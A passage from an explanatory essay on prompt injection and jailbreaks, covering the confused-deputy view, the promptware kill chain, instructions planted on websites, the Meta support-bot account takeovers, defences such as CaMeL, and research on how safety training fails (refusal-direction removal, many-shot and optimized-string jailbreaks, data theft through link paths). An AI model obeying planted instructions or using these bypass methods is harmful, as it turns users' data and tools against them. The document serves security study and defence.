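Because of this difference, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. By his account, SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led to better default settings. Databases already treated commands and data differently, so the remedy only had to enforce the difference. A model treats both as tokens, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Engineers who remember the decline of SQL injection may expect otherwise, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their applications.

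He suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*. In computer security, a deputy is a program with powers its user lacks, and it is confused when the user gets it to use them on the user's behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a computer's billing file because it records charges there. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

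Programmers can repair this by having the compiler check whether the user has permission to write to the file. The email assistant is a deputy too, since it can send mail as the owner and the stranger can't. But the same repair would require the assistant to identify whose instructions it is following at each step, which it can't do reliably once all the text is in one stream. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. If an organization can't accept that risk, he adds, the task may not suit a language model.

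Some companies that build these systems agree. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that one cannot solve indirect prompt injection and move on.

That it will always remain so is a prediction, and some recent results count against the most pessimistic version. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm working for Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios against three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None succeeded. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation.

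Even if the result holds up, it offers a different kind of assurance from a parameterized database query. If the attempts were independent, 720 failures would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4 per cent. Attempts that share a scenario are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. That rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but an attacker who sent a hundred thousand emails would succeed about 400 times. Against a parameterized query he would never succeed, however many surnames he tried.

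### Prompt injection as malware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the SQL comparison, which they think understates the consequences. SQL injection usually affects a database, while an injected instruction can use whatever tools and permissions the application has, including cameras, payment accounts and other people's inboxes. They call such attacks *promptware*, meaning malicious software that consists of a prompt. Bruce Schneier, whose broad definition of hacking appeared earlier, is one of the four researchers.

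Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, which they call a kill chain, a term security analysts use for the steps of a break-in. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context, and a jailbreak overcomes any refusal. The attacker can then have the model find out what data and tools it can reach, save the instructions where they will be read again, and fetch new ones. The last two stages are spreading to other programs or people and doing the intended damage. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip or merge stages.

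Persistence, the stage at which the assistant saves the instructions, changes the email example most. Once the stranger's sentence is in the assistant's notes about the owner, deleting the email no longer helps. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams made public within about ten days in July 2026.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents involving products in use. In their abstract, they report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. Either number would show that attacks have grown more elaborate than Goodside's taunt of 2022. But the review mixes demonstrations by researchers with incidents, so it can't show how often criminals carry out such attacks.

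### What people have planted on the web

Several companies have looked for planted instructions on public websites. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Most of the pages they found were articles about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether the phrase was part of the page's subject or suspiciously out of place, and then checked the results by hand.

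Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI agents change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and some told the agent to delete every file on the user's computer. The researchers thought the deletion command they examined was unlikely to work, and they saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

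Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search would also have missed unusual wordings, and the archive leaves out most social media.

In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes examples from live websites. One was addressed to agents that can make payments and included a PayPal link, a sum of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer. Sewani thinks it was meant for immediate use in an attack. Another used a page's metadata, which visitors don't see, to direct donations to a Stripe payment link.

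He may be right, but some of his other examples look like jokes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is to add the word "cows" to summaries. Sewani infers from similar wording on several sites that attackers share organized tools, but people copying a joke would also produce similar wording. He doesn't report that any agent obeyed. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

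A scam advertisement for "military glasses" had a clearer criminal purpose. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text on the page that told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on an advertisement checker in actual use. The article begins with a notice asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. The notice is itself an instruction in a web page, and an agent has no reliable way to give it priority over the instructions it warns about.

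There is far more evidence that the weakness exists in real products. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, where researchers had shown that attackers could steal data by planting text. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

There is still comparatively little evidence of criminals profiting from indirect injection. The criminals whose logs Cisco Talos described in August 2026 had working tools, but they gave the coding assistants instructions directly, so they did not need to hide instructions in anyone else's data.

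### The Instagram accounts

An incident involving Meta's support assistant bears on whether attackers persuade these systems or exploit faults in the software around them. In March 2026 Meta announced that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. At the end of May, instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram. Attackers took over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and list 20,225 people affected.

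Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video the attackers released. The attacker connected through a server near the target's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could use the code to set a new password.

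Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, attributed this to persuasion. He told Krebs on Security that support bots are as eager to help as human staff and just as easy to trick. Willison (2026), by contrast, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. In his view, Meta's mistake was connecting the bot to a system that let it skip the whole account recovery process.

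Meta's explanation is closer to Willison's. In a letter quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate part of the code kept the system from checking whether the new email address matched the one on the account. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, so its word alone wouldn't settle the matter.

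The attack supports this explanation, however. The message in the video gave the username and the new address, promised to send the code and ended with a thank-you. It contained no emergency, no claim of authority and no story about a lost phone. If Meta had used an ordinary web form with the same missing check, the attacker could have taken the account by typing the same two details, without persuading anyone. The attackers also admitted that their method failed on accounts protected by a second login step, which the assistant couldn't waive.

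The published accounts do not describe the assistant usually refusing such requests and giving way only to certain stories, which would favour persuasion as the explanation. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that when Instagram required extra proof of identity, some attackers apparently supplied fake videos made from the target's pictures. This deception was aimed at the identity check and did not require persuading the chatbot.

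The missing check explains the incident better, and it makes the assistant an ordinary, fixable confused deputy. The assistant had the power to send a reset code and used it for someone who had no right to one. A model immune to flattery and false urgency would have made the same mistake, because nothing in the conversation showed who owned the account. Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

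Constantin describes another case that involved no persuasion. Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in a user's browser could start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a mouse click. The software never checked that a person had clicked. Whoever wrote such an extension could, for example, use the assistant to read the user's Gmail.

### Designing around the flaw

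If a model can't reliably identify whose instructions it is following, the limits on what it may do have to be in ordinary code, where no wording can change them. One long-standing limit is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C reports a version for language models from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading the stranger's email could then do little more than the stranger could, such as write to the shop.

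This rule would make the assistant much safer but much less useful. The owner wants it to read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund, and the rule removes the last two abilities just when they are needed. She could approve each action herself, but people soon start approving requests without checking them. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Midway through, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. Anthropic published the study in support of its automatic alternative to human approval, which it calculated would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

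Willison himself advises against combining three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private information and send it to the attacker. Removing any one prevents the theft. An email assistant has all three by design, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it and the assistant can reply.

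Outward communication is usually the easiest to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts the network requests that could carry data away. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the trade-off was worthwhile for people at higher risk, but that the mode was not meant for everyone because it removes some functions. Willison admired the design but said its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

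Such restrictions can have flaws. Anthropic allowed Claude's web-reading tool to visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already read. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with more links. Hidden instructions on the site got Claude to spell out private details by choosing which links to follow. The site recorded Claude's path, which gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had read, which fixed the flaw but removed a useful function. Unlike the underlying weakness in the model, this was an error in a written rule that programmers could find and correct.

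The trifecta also covers only data theft. A planted command to delete files works without access to private data or outward communication, so an agent that can delete things needs other limits.

The most ambitious designs separate planning from reading. Willison proposed using two models: a privileged one that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this into a system called CaMeL.

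Suppose the owner asks the system to send Tom the price list in Fern Nurseries' latest email. The planning model receives only her request and writes a short program to find the email, have the reading model extract the price list, look up Tom's address in her contacts, and send the list to that address. Separate software runs the program. Hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the email. A parameterized query likewise fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives.

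Separating the models doesn't protect the values the program handles, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. If the owner asks for the list to go to the address given in the email, whoever wrote the email chooses the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels. The shop could use a rule to block private documents from going to an address that came from an outside email.

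*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), however, calls the built-in division between two models rigid. It also warns that systems which track information in this way often relax their guarantees to stay usable, so anyone relying on such a system has reason to check where its guarantees have been relaxed.

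The rigidity matters most when the next step depends on what a message contains. If the owner asks the assistant to deal with the morning's emails, the planner has almost no information to plan with. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A better planner could write a program with a branch for each likely kind of email, but it would still have to foresee what those kinds are.

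Attackers have also found ways around simpler designs that fix the plan in advance. Brodt and colleagues describe planted text that adds a conditional instruction to the main conversation. The instruction takes effect in a later turn, when the user types something ordinary, such as a word of thanks. Even CaMeL can't guarantee a truthful summary. The reading model has no tools, but hidden text could still get it to report that Fern Nurseries has gone out of business, and the owner might act on that herself.

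### The user who crosses no boundary

All of these defences depend on a boundary between people whose instructions count and people whose text is only material for the model to process. Indirect injection and a forged notice from management both clearly cross it. But the customer who asked for a theatre scene containing an abusive letter did not, because he was a user whose requests the shop had invited, and his message did not disguise its source.

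If a model could tell with certainty who had written each word it read, the stranger's hidden sentence and the forged notice would stop working. The theatre scene would still work, because the model has to treat the customer's message as an instruction in order to serve him. It must then judge whether the instruction is acceptable, which depends on what he is asking for and why. Knowing who wrote each word also wouldn't have exposed the false pretexts in the Cisco Talos logs, because those criminals were using their own assistants.

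Willison accepts this limit because he regards jailbreaking as a different issue from prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues try to include both by calling a jailbreak "privilege escalation", the usual term for gaining powers on a computer that one's account doesn't have. They concede that a model has no such accounts, and that "privilege" here means its willingness to do something it can already do. The term is a loose analogy, because an operating system checks an account's permissions against a stored list, while a model has only its learned tendency to refuse.

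The remedies have the same limit. Removing an agent's tools reduces the harm a jailbroken model can do by sending, buying or deleting things. It doesn't prevent the abusive letter, because the harm is in the text, and a chatbot has to be able to produce text.

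## The view that it is a failure of model training

On this view, prompt attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a trained system do what its trainers tried to prevent. When the garden shop's chatbot writes an abusive letter because a customer asked for a theatre scene, the developer had trained the model to refuse such letters, but the training didn't cover this way of asking. The attack involves no text from a third party and no missing check in the code. An older example is the altered photographs that image classifiers labelled as ostriches. People who hold this view see no more reason to say that a grandmother story persuades a chatbot than that altered pixels persuade a classifier. They think "persuades" describes how the exchange looks to a reader, but the explanation has to come from what the model learned and how it computes a reply.

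Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, supplied the vocabulary that later papers still use. They also pointed out that jailbreaks differ from the ostrich pictures because they draw out an ability the model has rather than cause a mistake. One jailbreak template also often works for many requests, and people can usually read it.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues call the first failure *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless in itself. In ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows such an agreement, so the model's training in text prediction then makes it more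 likely to answer.

They tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The model answered 22 per cent of the requests. When the prompt required the reply to open only with "Hello!", the model answered 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent with no attack. With another prompt, which banned common words of refusal, it answered 25 per cent. When they reversed that prompt's rules to encourage apology, it answered none.

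The second failure is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it, so it has abilities that the safety examples don't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, and when both the request and the answer were in Base64, it complied 34 per cent of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it mostly failed to understand the request. Competing objectives have a rough human parallel, since people also find it awkward to refuse after saying yes, but mismatched generalization has none, because people don't grant a request they would otherwise refuse just because it is in code.

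Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack on it failed, and it even refused a harmless question in the same role-play format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests tested, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Wei and colleagues studied models from 2023 and could not see how the companies had trained them, so the evidence for their account was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said that the specific reasons for failure were poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalization with attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination. FAR.AI's random combinations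 produced universal attacks on some leading models but none on others, which suggests that developers can make the training cover much more, or use other safeguards to catch what it misses.

The two categories can also both fit the same attack. The theatre scene could count as competing objectives, because the model was following an instruction to write a play, or as mismatched generalization, because few safety examples were plays. Since either label can be applied after an attack has worked, the categories don't help much to predict which attacks will work. Critics usually make this objection to psychological terms.

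### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more exact account is that safety training can appear to work while changing little more than the opening of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without safety training, the model continued the refusal because that is how such sentences go on in ordinary text.

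To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models one token at a time. For a request *x* and a harmful reply *y*, they calculated

KL( p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_untrained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

which measures how much the two models differ in their predictions for the *k*th token once the earlier part of the harmful reply is in place. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

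On this view, a model that has begun to answer a harmful request tends to continue because of its training examples. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain a burglary and then switch to a refusal. By the later stage, when the model learns from scores on its own replies, it has already learned to open with a refusal, so it rarely produces a bad beginning and is rarely penalized for continuing from one. The same explanation covers several attacks. Asking for a cheerful opening, regenerating a reply until it happens to begin well, and searching by computer for text that makes "Sure" more likely all get the model past the first few words, where it would normally refuse.

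Later work has shown that the shallowness is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0 on the paper's scale, against 3.3 for a standard method, and the models resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal activity at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker at the words of the reply itself. Information about the harm was therefore available well past the opening, but the model made little use of it in choosing its next word.

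### A direction for refusal

Researchers can look for refusal inside a model as well as in its replies. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open models. At each layer and token position they examined, they averaged the points for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. For each model, they kept the arrow, **r**, that best controlled refusals.

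They then removed it. If **u** is the arrow scaled to length one, each point **x** in the model's calculations becomes

**x** − (**u** · **x**)**u**,

which leaves everything about **x** unchanged except how far it lies along the arrow. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests but did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Adding the arrow had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

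This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers made refusals appear or disappear by changing one thing inside the model. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what the arrow represents, and it could be "danger" or "harm" as easily as "refuse". The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and they warned that the leading commercial systems might work differently.

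*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the same kind of direction from two later models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used it to switch refusals on and off. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two results from 2025 that revise the original claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole families of directions can control it. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the model still represented the request as harmful.

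The second revision matters for the social engineering view because a "persuaded" model might represent the request as harmless, like an assistant who believes the caller is from head office, or represent it as harmful and comply anyway, like an assistant who doubts the caller but gives in. The Wharton study could not show whether Marie Curie's name worked as false evidence or as pressure. Measuring both directions while a model reads the prompt might distinguish the two.

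### Hundreds of invented answers

A model learns from its prompt as well as from its training. If a prompt contains ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh English word, the model will probably translate it. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that this ability, known as in-context learning, can be used to get past a model's refusals. They filled a single prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answered one forbidden question after another, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but the attack worked consistently with 256.

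The improvement followed a regular curve. If *P* is the probability of a given harmful reply after *n* examples, then on average

−log *P* = *C* n^(−α) + *K*.

*C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, *α* how quickly it learns from examples, and *K* the limit that no number of examples can get past. Ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not lower *α*, so it made the attack longer without preventing it. If *K* is zero, for example, and training doubles *C*, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples, or four times as many if *α* is one half. Similar curves appeared on tasks unrelated to safety, such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as the French lesson. Removing that mechanism might also make the model much less useful.

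One of their variations bears on commitment, the principle with the largest effect in the Wharton study. When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels in the dialogue, so that the "user" gave the forbidden answers, the attack still worked and even seemed to work somewhat better. If the model had been staying consistent with what it had already agreed to, the swap should have weakened the attack. The psychological account could still hold, because the model's representation of substitute labels came to resemble that of the real ones as the examples went on. Even so, the attack requires no prior commitment from the model, since the model wrote none of the answers in the dialogue.

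All the models in that study date from 2023, but the idea is still in use, as FAR.AI's building blocks from 2026 include invented turns.

### Drift from one persona to another

Many attackers describe their attacks as bringing out a different character, and the word "persona" may connect this description with the explanation based on training. A language model learns to continue text by all sorts of speakers. Further training makes one speaker, the helpful assistant who follows the rules, by far the most likely. A conversation might then give the model evidence about who is speaking.

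A toy calculation shows how this could work. The numbers are invented. Suppose that at the start the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the rule-keeping persona over one that ignores the rules, and that each turn of a manipulative conversation doubles the odds of the other persona. After *n* turns its probability is

2ⁿ / (99 + 2ⁿ).

That gives the other persona a probability of 1 per cent at the start, 7 per cent after three turns, 24 after five and 39 after six. After seven turns the odds are 128 to 99 in its favour, or about 56 per cent. Each turn changes the odds by the same factor, yet someone watching the replies would see almost nothing happen for several turns and then a rapid change. If better training raised the starting odds against the other persona about a hundredfold, to 9,999 to 1, it would only delay the point at which that persona becomes the likelier one from the seventh turn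 to the fourteenth.

The results of Anil and colleagues support this picture in that evidence accumulates over the prompt and safety training changes the starting point more than the rate of learning. But the toy model is wrong about the shape of the curve. It predicts that the remaining resistance roughly halves with each turn once the other persona is well ahead, whereas the results follow a power law, in which later examples have less and less effect. That is reasonable, since the two-hundredth forbidden answer adds little evidence to the first 199. The factor can also fall below one, as when later messages from the man with the Android televisions made the model in the Cisco Talos logs more suspicious.

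A single switch between two personas is also too simple an explanation. When Anil and colleagues used only examples of discrimination, the model still refused requests to help with deception, but it helped when the examples came from many other categories. A calculation with more than two personas could explain this. Discriminatory answers fit a speaker with only that vice as well as they fit a speaker with every vice, and only varied examples make the second speaker more likely.

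Persona is central to Liu and Lin's theory. They argue that a description of a character selects a "psychological state", and that a jailbreak happens when that character becomes more likely to comply than to refuse. They write this condition as an inequality, but it holds for every successful jailbreak, including those with no character, so it restates the outcome without explaining it.

Older results from Wei and colleagues also show that an evil persona is not enough to make a model comply. One popular role-play prompt got GPT-4 to answer 75 per cent of their requests, while another, called Evil Confidant, got it to answer none. When they moved Evil Confidant from the user's message to the system prompt, it worked 53 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to its dense instructions and the opening it demanded, which again exploit competing objectives. A model can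 also stop refusing without changing persona. In preliminary checks by Arditi and colleagues, removing the refusal direction left the models' conversational manner largely unchanged.

A persona can explain a model's replies only if researchers can measure it separately from those replies. Anthropic's 2026 work on an "assistant axis" looks for the assistant's character in a model's internal activity. Researchers can test any such measure with an intervention like the one on refusal. If a conversation moves the model away from its usual persona before it complies, and holding the persona in place restores the refusals, then "it slipped out of character" describes a cause of the compliance as well as an impression of it.

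### The tipping-point formula

In October 2026 two physicists at George Washington University drew interest with a formula for when a chatbot turns from good answers to bad ones. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), which presents the theory, appeared as a preprint in February and in the journal *Patterns* in October. The theory concerns attention, the part of a model that sets how much weight each earlier token gets in the choice of the next.

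Johnson and Huo reduce the whole model to one attention unit and represent the prompt, the good answers and the bad answers as three arrows, **A**, **B** and **D**. The dot product of two arrows is larger the longer they are and the more nearly they point the same way. If **A**·**D** is greater than **A**·**B**, the first output is already bad. Otherwise the model starts with good outputs, and each one joins the text that influences the next. If **B**·**D** is greater than **B**·**B**, every good output pulls the model a little further towards the bad answers, until it tips. For a single prompt, the number of good outputs before that happens is

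n* = (**A**·**B** − **A**·**D**) e^(**A**·**B**/T) / [(**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**) e^(**B**·**B**/T)],

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. Earlier turns add further terms to the top line. In the preprint's own two-dimensional illustration, inserting text that leans towards **D** makes the model tip after one good output. With *T* set to 1, text that leans equally far the other way delays it until after four.

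As in the toy calculation, small influences add up to a sudden change. But the influences in the toy calculation are the attacker's turns, whereas here the model's own good answers can lead to the bad one.

The preprint tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, the best known of which was GPT-2 from 2019. In the headline result, the formula predicted 16 of 18 cases correctly. Always guessing that the model would tip immediately would have been right in 13, and chance could easily explain the three-case difference. Both failures involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" contains the tokens of the bad answer but means the same as the good one. News reports on the published version give other totals, perhaps because they leave out different borderline cases. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 of 21, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple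 Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 of 19.

The main difficulty in applying the theory to jailbreaks is that models like GPT-2 have no safety training to overcome, so GPT-2 isn't bypassing a refusal when it says the Earth is flat. Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, raised this objection in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, and compared the method to explaining a car by studying one spark plug. Johnson replied that frontier systems work by the same basic mechanism and that some of the models tested were fairly large. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), compares the theory with models of up to 12 billion parameters. According to the preprint, safety training can move the good and bad answers far enough apart to prevent tipping on a given subject, but a new subject or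 a hostile prompt could bring it back. This is mismatched generalization described in terms of physics. Nobody has yet tested the formula on the models where it would matter most.

### Strings that mean nothing

The best evidence for the training view comes from attacks that clearly aren't persuasion. A program adds filler text after a forbidden request, changes the filler token by token, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe several such methods in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*. Arditi and colleagues report that Llama-2 7B complied with none of 159 requests when asked plainly, but with 34.5 per cent when each was followed by a string made for it. For Qwen 7B, the rate rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent.

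Arditi and colleagues also looked at what one of these strings did inside a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the string, and with random tokens of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random tokens but fell to about the level of a harmless request with the optimized string. Eight attention units that normally feed this signal had shifted from the instruction to the string. The finding covers only one string and one model, but it comes closer to a full explanation than any account yet available of the grandmother story, and it doesn't involve grief, authority or trust.

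Optimized strings show that a jailbreak can work without psychology, but not that psychology plays no part when the text is fluent. They also have practical weaknesses. The criminals in Cisco's logs used lies written in plain sentences. Dong and colleagues note that optimized strings are easy to detect, and it is uncertain whether a string built on an open model will work on a closed one.

A description can also be useful for what it predicts. Someone playing against a chess program does better to think about the threat to its king than about its code, although the code produces every move. Someone who knew about social proof might have guessed the Wharton group's finding that a model is swayed by surveys of people but not of AIs, which the idea of "competing objectives" would not have suggested to them. But the predictions are patchy, since the Wharton study's neutral prompts differed greatly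 from one another and the *PsychJail* attacker left many tactics unused. The training view also has successes, such as predicting that Base64 fails on a model too weak to read it, which no theory of persuasion would have suggested.

### An experiment to separate them

Both sides agree that models learned their behavior from text, so evidence that training matters won't settle the dispute. They disagree about when resistance to one attack will carry over to another. If psychological categories correspond to something in the model, resistance to one appeal to authority should carry over to others, even if they are worded differently. If the categories are only labels, resistance should carry over only to attacks with similar wording.

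The garden shop could test this with its forbidden word. The developer trains a copy of the chatbot never to write "slug" for anyone who claims authority. The training examples are several hundred forged notices from head office, all written in the same stiff official style. Testers then try two new sets of messages on the original and the copy. One set claims authority in a very different style, such as a casual note from the owner's accountant. The other keeps the official style and vocabulary but relies on flattery. People who haven't seen the results judge which appeal each message makes and how persuasive it is, and a program measures how close each message's wording is to the training examples.

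If the copy resists the accountant but still gives in to the officially worded flattery, the category "authority" predicts the result and the wording does not. If it instead gives in to the accountant and resists the flattery, the psychologists would have named the attacks correctly without explaining them. The testers would need several appeals and styles, because a single pair could give either result by chance. They should also include some optimized strings to see whether training against forged notices affects them.

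Recording the model's internal activity during the test would also show how the successful messages work. If they lower the signal for harm, or in this case for breaking the owner's rule, the model has accepted a false story. If they lower only the signal for refusal, they work the same way as the meaningless strings, despite being written in ordinary English.

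## Whether skilled human attackers keep an advantage

If attacking models is a craft of its own, people should get better at it with practice, and what they learn should still help against new models. The work should also be hard to automate, and developers should struggle to train models to resist attacks. Contests and experiments have tested some of these predictions, which can't be settled by interviews.

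### What practice adds

HackAPrompt, the 2023 contest, offered $37,500 in prizes and drew people from more than 50 countries. They solved nine of its ten challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji. Contestants could test prompts on a practice page. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* reports that 7.7 per cent of 560,161 practice prompts worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 41,596 prompts in official entries. Most of the gap probably comes from people entering prompts they had already seen work, rather than from a difference between beginners and experts. The practice prompts were anonymous, so it's impossible to tell from them whether any one person improved.

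Even in 2023, some of the best human attackers had partly automated their work. Their teams built software to share prompts, test them in bulk and help shorten them, since shorter prompts scored higher.

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, found that self-rated experts got detailed answers from GPT-3.5 more often than novices, some of whom got only refusals. Novices were those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10. Everyone tried to get the model to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked, and the researchers graded the replies by hand.

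The two groups' methods suggest that the experts knew existing jailbreaks and knew that a direct request was unlikely to work. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, which never worked. Only 11 of the 46 experts tried that. Most experts adapted well-known jailbreaks, often keeping the name of a famous persona such as DAN. This knowledge is useful only until developers block those prompts. Attackers interviewed by Inie and colleagues had seen that happen from week to week. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect someone, and everyone who took this approach succeeded at least once.

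Participants decided when to stop, so some of the experts' advantage may have come from persistence. The study also used only one request and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Later contests targeted agents instead of chatbots. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges assessed each attack, and experts at the UK and US government institutes could hear appeals. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

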